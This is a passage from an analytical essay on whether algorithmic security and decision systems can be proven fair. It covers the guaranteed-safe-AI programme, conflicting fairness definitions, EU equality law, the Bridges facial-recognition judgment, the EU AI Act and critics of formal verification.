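The first premise seems right, although a specification need not be a formula. Suppose a panel of citizens reviews 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and calls 950 of them fair. This result supports a guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the panel would approve at least 93% of all the system's decisions. The specification is "this panel would call the decision fair". Dalrymple and colleagues also allow definitions based on how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. But another panel might disagree, and people who judge one case at a time may not notice that most of the errors affect one group.

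Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a verifier to work with several specifications, each weighted by how likely it is to be the right one. This helps when a system can satisfy them all. Suppose a regulator gives equal precision and equal error rates each a 50% chance of being the right definition of fairness. If base rates differ and the system makes false accusations, the impossibility theorems show that it can't meet both exactly. Even a perfect verifier could then certify at most a 50% chance that the system meets the right one. Looser versions might be compatible, but someone would have to decide how loose they can be.

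The second premise needs more support than the theorems provide. They prove that certain definitions of fairness conflict, but one of those definitions could still be correct. Robert Long, for example, thinks that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness at all, so on his view their conflict with calibration does not show that fairness cannot be defined. Defending the premise requires an argument that several conflicting definitions each have a legitimate claim to define fairness.

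The premise is also ambiguous. It could mean that no one definition suits every system, or that no definition suits any particular system. The first claim is much easier to defend, but the argument depends on the second, because a bank doesn't need a definition that would also work for university admissions.

### Equality law as a test

Courts have to decide whether real people suffered discrimination, so their practice is evidence about the second premise. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) examines European non-discrimination law and concludes that it depends too much on context for a program to apply it.

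A typical claim of indirect discrimination concerns a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. If the claimant presents enough evidence of this, the defendant must justify the rule, usually by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Judges decide whom to compare with whom, how serious the harm is and which evidence counts. Wachter and colleagues find that the law lacks fixed statistical thresholds by design, because the seriousness of a disparity depends on factors such as the type of harm and whether it reflects a wider injustice. They call this approach "contextual equality" and regard its flexibility as an advantage.

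They also warn that if the law names no measure, developers can choose whichever one makes their system look best. People may notice signs of prejudice when a human discriminates against them, but someone a program treats unfairly, such as a person wrongly matched in a police face search, may never find out.

Wachter and colleagues propose a standard statistic, called conditional demographic disparity, to make the evidence more consistent. It compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people accepted, within categories of otherwise comparable people. In the following example, a bank refuses 1% of applicants with a long financial record and 4% of those with a short one, whatever their origin.

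| | Long record | Short record | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens: applied | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Citizens: refused | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Migrants: applied | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Migrants: refused | 10 | 160 | 170 |
| Migrants' share of those refused | 10% | 80% | 57% |
| Migrants' share of those accepted | 10% | 80% | 33% |

Overall, migrants make up 57% of the people refused but only 33% of those accepted. Within each category, the two shares are the same. The disparity therefore disappears only if length of record is a legitimate basis for comparison. A program can calculate every number in the table, but a judge has to decide which column matters. This is why Wachter and colleagues want to standardize the evidence and leave its interpretation to the courts.

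The statistic only partly suits security. Like demographic parity, it can be computed without knowing who is guilty, but it can show a disparity simply because fraud is more common in one group.

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) compares fairness metrics with the reasoning of the EU's Court of Justice and finds that the moral assumptions behind both are often unstated. Replacing a metric with a court's judgment therefore doesn't always make those assumptions clearer.

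The law sometimes sets exact rules. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. A verifier could check whether a pricing model uses sex as an input. Judges also settle individual cases, even when their reasoning doesn't fully apply to the next one. European law therefore supports the weaker reading of the second premise, that no one definition suits every system. It gives less support to the stronger reading, though an operator who adopts a definition today can't be sure a court will accept it later.

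### The Bridges judgment

In August 2020, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered a learned security system in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. He won on several grounds, including one based on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

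The court found that the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The judges understood those reasons but held that they did not relieve the police of their own duty. They also held that having an officer review each match before anyone acted on it was not enough, because people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

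Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased. The equality duty concerns how a public body reaches a decision, so the force had failed by not checking for bias. Part of this duty is easy to specify. Before using the software, the force must obtain error rates by race and sex and record how it took them into account, and an inspector could verify that it did so. But the court set no numerical limit on the difference in error rates that the police may accept, so the judgment does not settle, for example, whether police leaders were right to lower the face-search threshold after raising it.

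### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on suppliers and users of systems it classes as high-risk. Suppliers must manage risks throughout a system's life, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce such biases. If a system keeps learning in use, they must design it to limit the risk that biased outputs become the data for later decisions, as can happen when staff choose whom to investigate based on past flags.

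The Act requires appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness but, like the Bridges judgment, sets no maximum gap between groups. A supplier therefore can't prove compliance with the fairness duties by meeting a numerical limit in the Act. Technical standards may eventually provide more precise tests.

Some learned security systems fall outside these duties. The high-risk list includes remote biometric identification, which covers police face search, and systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. A model like Amsterdam's would probably count as high-risk. The list also includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A bank could therefore have to examine its lending model for bias under the Act but not its fraud detector, although a fraud flag is the more serious accusation. General equality and data protection law would still apply to both.

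The high-risk duties, originally due to start in August 2026, do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed by their use, such as face search, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Guarantees that do not settle what fairness is

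The argument from specification rules out an unqualified claim that a system is "provably fair". It leaves room for narrower guarantees.

An accountable body could choose the definition of fairness. Dalrymple and colleagues say that specifications should ideally come from collective deliberation, and that writing them down makes democratic oversight easier because outsiders can inspect and challenge them. The guarantee would then be that the system meets the definition the body chose. Societies set many other disputed limits this way, such as those on pollution. But in security, the people who bear most of the errors may be a small minority, and a majority could vote for a definition that suits everyone else. People would need a way to appeal the choice, and operators would have to repeat their proofs whenever it changed.

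Partial specifications can rule out clear wrongs without defining fairness completely. A bank might prove that its model never uses ethnicity, and show from samples that it wrongly flags no more than 1% of innocent customers in any group. People who disagree about equal precision could still agree on both requirements. But an operator could present the partial guarantee as proof of fairness, or improve the measured property at the expense of others. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of this under the name Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people make it a target.

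Procedures are often easier to guarantee than outcomes. A police force could wrap its face search in ordinary software that withholds a candidate's name until two officers have recorded separate decisions. Engineers could prove that the software always enforces this rule, even if they can prove nothing about the neural network inside. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a similar approach for self-driving cars, in which engineers specify safety for the whole system even though they can't define correct behaviour for the part that recognizes objects.

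A system can guarantee that a check takes place without guaranteeing that the check catches mistakes. Engineers often calculate the benefit of a second safeguard by multiplying failure rates, which is valid only if the failures are independent. In face search they probably aren't, because the wrong candidates that the software returns look like the suspect. Suppose the software returns a wrong candidate in one search in 100. If officers accept one wrong candidate in 100, independent failures would give a combined rate of one in 10,000. If they instead accept one in five of these lookalikes, the combined rate is one in 500, which is 20 times as high. The rate could also differ between groups if officers find some groups' faces harder to tell apart.

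### Writing fairness requirements systematically

Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, blame much discrimination by software on requirements that nobody wrote precisely enough. Their example is a rule that a loan system must treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background". It doesn't say which decisions or error rates to compare, and "financial background" could mean income, employment or address. They list four things that a fairness requirement should state. For a bank's fraud detector, they might look like this:

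| What to state | Fraud detector |
|---|---|
| The people to protect | Innocent people who apply for an account |
| The protected characteristics | Age, sex and nationality |
| Features the bank may use even if they disadvantage a group | A mismatch between the applicant's internet address and stated residence |
| The definition of fairness | Equal false positive rates |

The third item is useful because it forces the bank to defend a disputed feature before building the model. The list is still not a full specification, because the bank would also need to state the largest permitted gap, the evidence required to show that the system stays within it, and who can change the limit.

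Ramadan and colleagues also show how programs that are acceptable separately can discriminate when connected. A bank may have a legal reason to use nationality when it assesses the risk of money laundering. If it passes the risk score to a second model that sets credit limits, nationality can influence those too. Suppose the first model adds 20 points for applicants from one country, and the second cuts the credit limit by €50 for every point. An applicant from that country would then get a limit €1,000 lower than an otherwise identical applicant from another country. The credit model passes the flip test on its own because it has no input for nationality, but the two models together fail it.

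This complicates the plan to build guaranteed systems from verified parts, because engineers must also specify what the parts may send each other. The bank could let the first model send only "cleared" or "not cleared", and a verifier for ordinary software could confirm that nothing else gets through. Nationality would then not affect cleared applicants' credit limits by this route, though it might still reach the credit model through a proxy.

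To help engineers write such requirements, Ramadan and colleagues plan a knowledge graph, a database that records concepts and the connections between them. One part would hold general knowledge about fairness and the law, and another would hold the rules of a particular field, such as banking. Engineers would use the graph to fill in standard sentence templates, and a second tool would check designs against the resulting requirements. The project is still a plan, so there is no evidence yet that it produces better requirements. A graph could record that a court once accepted a certain feature, but deciding whether a new case is similar enough would take the kind of judgment that Wachter and colleagues say can't be automated.

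Checking the requirements also takes data that operators may not be allowed to collect. EU law forbids discrimination, while data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity. The AI Act eases this conflict by letting providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

### Critics and defenders of provable safety

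Much of the criticism of guaranteed safe AI concerns world models. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that one group of proposals would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, one that includes every way people might behave.

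This objection is serious for systems that detect human adversaries. A sound model of fraudsters would have to include a thief who submits the same record as an honest customer. If the bank accepts that customer, it also accepts the thief, so the guaranteed detection rate against the worst possible fraudster is zero. A useful guarantee has to assume that some features are too expensive to fake, as Chen and colleagues did for spam accounts, and that assumption can become false. The problem affects a limit on false positives less, because that limit depends only on how the system treats honest people.

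Another common objection is that proofs apply to mathematical symbols and not to physical things. This objection is weaker for malware detectors than for face search. A file already consists of symbols, and a proof can cover every version of it, whereas lighting, camera angles and ageing all affect an image of a face. But digital systems still run on physical hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

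Defenders reply that critics often attack a stronger claim than the programme makes. Agustín Martínez Suñé, answering one critic online, pointed out that the programme aims for a measurable limit on the probability of harm, not a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety method, including ordinary testing, depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems the best argument for applying the approach to fairness. Amsterdam's test results also depended on the assumption that past investigations resembled ordinary applications. A written population model would have given outsiders a specific claim to challenge before the pilot.

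A commenter on the same post calls it "risible" to claim that researchers will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. The commenter supports monitoring systems while they are in use, but adds that monitoring would be pointless if people had a guarantee. That is true of an unconditional guarantee. The bank's guarantee holds only while newcomers stay within a stated range, so the bank would use monitoring to detect when they no longer do.

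The two sides also disagree about cost. Dalrymple and colleagues expect verification to become cheaper with use, because developers can reuse specifications and tools on each new system. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety, and he thinks that building such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. For security classifiers, which are already narrow, the relevant drawbacks are retraining time and missed attacks. Chen and colleagues' spam-account detector, for example, missed more spam once it had to satisfy all five properties. Reusing the specification would not prevent those misses, and developers would need to regularly revise the list of features that are expensive to fake.

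The physicist Max Tegmark also contributed to the position paper. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he argues that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. He describes a method that extracts readable code from a trained network and then proves the code correct, but his example is a toy program that adds numbers. Addition has one right answer, whereas a detector trained on past investigations can reproduce their bias even when all its code is readable.

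The comparison with drugs fits security systems fairly well. Drug regulators work without an agreed definition of health by requiring companies to choose specific outcomes before a trial and to report both benefits and side effects. A regulator could similarly require a supplier of face search to state, before any police force uses it, an upper limit on false matches and a lower limit on correct ones for each ethnic group. If a force later changed the match threshold, it would have to publish new limits for every group.
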